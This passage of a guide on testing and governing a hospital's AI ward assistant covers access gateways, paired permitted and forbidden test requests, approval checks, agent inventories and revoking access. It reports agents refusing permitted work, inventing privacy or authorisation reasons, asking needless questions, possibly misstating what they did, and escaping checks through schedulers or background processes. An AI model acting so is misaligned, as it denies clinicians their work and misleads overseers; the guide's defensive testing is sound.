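The last route matters because a control can check only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent can act. It compares a control's own log with a record from the operating system's kernel, the core software that programs use to reach files and the network, and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something else, such as a network block. According to its analysis, a gateway misses jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler and background processes that keep running after the original call. The test workload used only four of the 15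 paths, so much of the analysis is still untested.

A hospital can more simply compare the EHR's log with the gateway's. Any change made under the assistant's identity that has no entry in the gateway's log has bypassed the gateway's check.

The hospital should run most of these tests in a copy of the EHR with invented patients, but the copy may have different settings from the live system. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly cautions that its results come from a simulated authorisation layer, not the live product. The hospital should therefore repeat a few tests in the live EHR, using a dummy patient whose orders can't reach the pharmacy.

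### Testing permitted requests as well

A test set made up entirely of forbidden requests would give full marks to an assistant that refused everything. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, avoid this by testing in pairs. Both halves of a pair contain the same request, and only one fact differs, such as whether the user has the necessary permission or whether the software could verify a document's author. The model should act in one half and refuse in the other, and it passes only if it gets both right. Ten models attempted 135 pairs set in an invented consulting firm:

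| What the model was told | Both halves right | Acted in both | Acted in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Who wrote each document | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| What the user may do | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% |
| Both facts | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% |

In the few remaining pairs, the model got both halves wrong. The extra information greatly reduced unauthorised actions but hardly changed the share of pairs in which the model did nothing. Siu and colleagues calculate that a perfect check on every call would raise the pass rate to only 63%, because a gateway can't run a call the model never makes.

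In 22% of 500 examined failures on permitted requests, the model refused because the material seemed sensitive. In another 12%, it stated that an authorisation was missing, although the software had not reported this. The pattern was the same in a smaller set of 45 pairs in an invented hospital, where models acted in neither half of 35 to 42% of pairs.

The tests took place in April and May 2026, and newer models may refuse less. Some failures occurred because the test stopped each model after five turns. Even so, a hospital that measured only blocked attacks would have missed the larger problem in this experiment.

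The ward can build pairs of requests in the same way. In one pair, a nurse asks for a draft potassium order while on shift, then makes the same request after the shift ends. In other pairs, the second request could be for the patient in bed 14 instead of bed 12, raise the dose just above the pharmacy's limit, or come after the task grant expires. The hospital can add the retrieval leakage probes to the same set.

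### Three measures

Surapani and colleagues recommend test workflows in which someone has decided beforehand which calls are authorised. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise ten unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the thread. Reading the emails is authorised and forwarding them is not. With the right answers fixed in this way, the hospital can calculate three rates:

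| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised success | Forbidden attempts that took effect ÷ all forbidden attempts |
| Wrong refusal | Permitted requests refused or left undone ÷ all permitted requests |
| Approval mismatch | Tier 3 actions that ran without a valid, matching approval ÷ all tier 3 actions that ran |

For the first measure, testers should check the EHR, not the assistant's account of what it did, because an assistant might say it couldn't sign an order that it has in fact signed. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment agents in a simulated bank, likewise counts whether the payment goes through, not whether an attacker manipulated the model.

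The second measure also needs the policy log, because an assistant can give a false reason for a refusal. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tests for this with 12 tools, including one that fetches a medical record. The tools return empty or damaged results, and nothing in the instructions mentions privacy or permission, so a model that cites privacy has invented the reason. On the ward, "I'm not allowed to see that result" could mean that the policy check denied the request, that the laboratory system failed, or that the model never made the call. A policy author would fix the first, an engineer the second, and whoever maintains the assistant's instructions the third.

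Sometimes the assistant will ask the user before acting. *DelegationBench* (2026) treats permission as a separate reason to ask, since an agent can have every fact and still lack permission. Testers should count these questions separately. If Dr Patel has just requested a draft order and the assistant asks whether to draft it, the question wastes time and adds another prompt to click through, even though it isn't a refusal.

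To test approvals, staff approve an action and then change something before it runs. They might alter the dose, add a new blood result, withdraw the approval or let it expire. They might also try to reuse an approval, and they should have a clerk try to approve an action that needs a physician. The system should block the action in every case. After launch, software can compare the approved details with the final order for every tier 3 action, because the audit record already contains both.

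### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the hospital makes 300 forbidden attempts and none succeeds. By the 3 ÷ *n* approximation used earlier for serious errors, the true success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The approximation comes from the chance that *n* independent tests all come back clean when the true rate is *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the true success rate is 1% or more, the chance that all 300 attempts fail is at most 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or just under 5%. If one attempt succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true rate rises from about 1% to about 1.6%.

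The 1% limit applies to the test set as a whole. If 300 tests are spread evenly over 16 forbidden pairs, each pair gets about 19, and 19 clean tests show only that the rate for that pair is below about 15%. For the gateway's fixed rules, the hospital learns more by reading the rule for each pair than by repeating the test.

Test runs are hard to make independent. Sending policy software an identical call 300 times amounts to one test. Similarly, if testers write ten letters and plant each in 30 patients' records, the model may respond to a letter the same way whichever patient's record it is in. The 300 runs would then provide little more evidence than ten. After ten independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (95% upper confidence bound).

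The result also covers only cases like those tested. The calculation assumes that attempts come from the same mixture as the tests, but an attacker can keep changing the wording until something works. *APort Vault* limits its own zero result to a correctly configured policy engine and does not claim that misconfiguration is impossible.

A success rate below 1% for forbidden attempts may still be too high. If there are 20 such attempts a day on the ward, a 1% rate means one success about every five days. That might be tolerable for a mistaken entry on the pharmacist's review list, but not for signing an order. The hospital should therefore make sure that no credential in the gateway can sign orders, and use the tests to confirm this.

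When a test finds a fault, staff should fix it and then write new tests, because passing the old ones shows only that the known fault is gone.

### Keeping an inventory

The hospital can test only the agents it knows about. Each one needs an entry in an inventory, which for the ward assistant might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named pharmacist, with a deputy |
| Purpose | Answer medication questions, draft orders and message the pharmacy |
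| Identity | Its own account, separate from the night monitor's |
| Permissions | The assistant's role, with the date of the last review |
| Versions | Model, instructions, tools and policy |
| Credentials | Where they are stored and when they expire |
| Last test | Date, results and any faults still open |

Staff also have to look for agents that nobody has registered. The EHR's authorisation server lists the apps that hold tokens, and the EHR's logs may show a clinician's account opening charts faster than a person could. Neither method would find a tool that never connects to the EHR, such as a note-taking app on someone's phone.

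A survey for Imprivata, the security company quoted earlier, suggests that such gaps are common. *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that Vanson Bourne surveyed 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) specifies that 72% reported AI tools or agents going into use without formal IT approval "at least occasionally", so the figure would include organizations where this is rare.

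Imprivata sells access management products and has announced one for AI agents, so it benefits if hospitals worry about this. In *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, Brinsa (2026) adds that Imprivata's report does not give the fieldwork dates, response rate, questionnaire or recruitment method. The survey doesn't show what share of AI tools lacks approval, how many of those tools are agents, or whether any of them harmed a patient.

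Other surveys had similar findings, though they asked different questions. Wolters Kluwer (2026), also a vendor, found that 40% of health care staff and administrators had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 70% of 151 leaders had found a tool built with AI that handled patient data without the IT department's knowledge. These surveys justify searching for unlisted tools, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many a particular hospital will find.

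The Imprivata survey also found that 86% of leaders were confident they could control their agents' actions. Where a chief AI officer led AI strategy, 73% reported unapproved tools, compared with 44% where the chief information security officer did. Brinsa mentions the report's explanation that dedicated AI leaders may find more of the tools that were already there. A hospital that starts searching for unapproved tools should expect its count to rise at first.

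### Reviewing permissions and settings

Permissions become outdated when staff change jobs, a vendor changes a tool, or a project ends. The hospital should review an agent's permissions after each of these events. It should also give every standing permission an expiry date, so that if nobody notices the event, the permission still ends unless its owner renews it.

A regular check can also find permissions that the agent no longer uses:

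unused permissions = permissions in the agent's role − permissions used in the last 90 days

If the assistant on a surgical ward has not drafted an order for three months because physicians there prefer to enter orders themselves, the hospital should remove its permission to draft orders on that ward. A permission's owner may keep it despite rare use by recording a reason and a new expiry date. After the hospital removes a permission, testers should attempt the operation it allowed, confirm that the gateway refuses it, and add the case to the list of forbidden pairs.

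The log can't show whether an agent needs the permissions it uses. An agent that habitually searches a patient's whole record will appear to need all of it, so someone still has to check whether a narrower search would be enough.

Settings can also drift apart across machines. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a health technology company whose machines ran different versions of the same software and had different security controls. An audit found 12 access keys in a startup file on one agent's machine. On two machines, any program could read the file that held the agent's credentials, and on another, a startup file exposed a key for the company's AI service. Six of the nine had no serious or moderate findings.

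The company fixed the four serious findings on the day it discovered them. Maiti reports removing the exposed keys from the startup files and saving backups of those files, but does not mention cancelling the keys. A hospital should always cancel exposed keys, because copies may survive, including in the backups.

This account is useful because it gives specific faults in working agents, which companies seldom publish. It is weaker as evidence that the fixes worked. Maiti reports 90 days of progressive hardening, but the dated steps run from 3 February to 11 March 2026, which is 36 days. Several moderate findings were still open, and the migration to the full design, which includes a separate program to hold the credentials, was unfinished. Maiti argues that the defences address known attacks but does not report repeating those attacks against the fleet.

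Maiti also has an interest in the result, as a vice-president at the health technology company Commure and the founder of nFactor Technologies. The nine agents come from one company, so they can't show how common such faults are elsewhere.

The auditor in this case was itself an AI agent that could access and repair all nine machines, which Maiti acknowledges made it the most valuable target in the fleet. The company logged the agent's actions where the agent could not alter them, and Maiti suggests separating scanning from repair in future. On a ward, an ordinary program could compare each agent's settings with the approved version every night and report any difference to a person, who would decide what to change.

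### Revoking access quickly

Permissions can also outlast a person's job. The clearest published case is in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). A physician left a hospital in June 2023, but the organiser of a regular meeting about liver patients never removed him from the invitation. He had joined the meeting group with his personal email address, against hospital policy, so the invitation stayed in his personal calendar.

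In September 2024, he installed Otter.ai, an AI note-taker, on his own device. The tool found the invitation and joined the meeting on 23 September without him. The physicians discussed seven patients, and the tool automatically emailed a summary and access to the transcript. The information included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment.

Of the 65 people on the mailing list, 53 told the hospital that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not reply. The commissioner's office advised the hospital to make the request itself and to audit its procedures for departing staff, including calendar invitations. It also recommended a virtual lobby, where the host must admit each participant.

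The hospital had already blocked AI note-takers on its own network, but this probably would not have prevented the breach, because the tool belonged to a former employee and joined through a personal calendar. Removing the physician from the invitation in 2023 would have prevented it, as would having the host check the list of participants.

The letter relies largely on what the hospital reported, and one incident cannot show how often this happens. The note-taker never went through a policy check, so the case does not test role-based controls on an approved agent. But it shows that an invitation can work as a permission. The physician himself had attended none of these meetings since leaving, as Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, so the outdated invitation did no visible harm until software began to act on it.

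When someone leaves, the hospital should therefore end their logins, task grants, standing approvals and invitations together, and find a new owner for any agent they were responsible for. It also needs a way to stop an agent at once, including work that is already under way. Staff can practise this with the dummy patient by cutting off the assistant at 2 p.m. while several tasks are unfinished:

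| Unfinished at 2 p.m. | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A message waiting in the pharmacy queue | The gateway cancels it and tells the nurse who requested it |
| A message due when a blood result arrives | The gateway cancels it, and the nurse takes over |
| A tier 3 request waiting for Dr Patel | It closes, and Dr Patel can no longer approve it |
| A draft order in the EHR | It stays unsigned, with a warning that the assistant has been stopped |
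| A search by a sub-agent | The gateway refuses its next call |
| A request that the pharmacy has already accepted | A person phones the pharmacy |

This exercise measures the time from the cut-off to the last action that takes effect. Tokens can lengthen that time because some systems accept them until they expire, without checking for cancellation. A 15-minute token could therefore keep working for up to 15 minutes. If the gateway holds every token, it can refuse the assistant's calls immediately. A copy of a token anywhere else would still work, so the exercise should include an attempt to use one.
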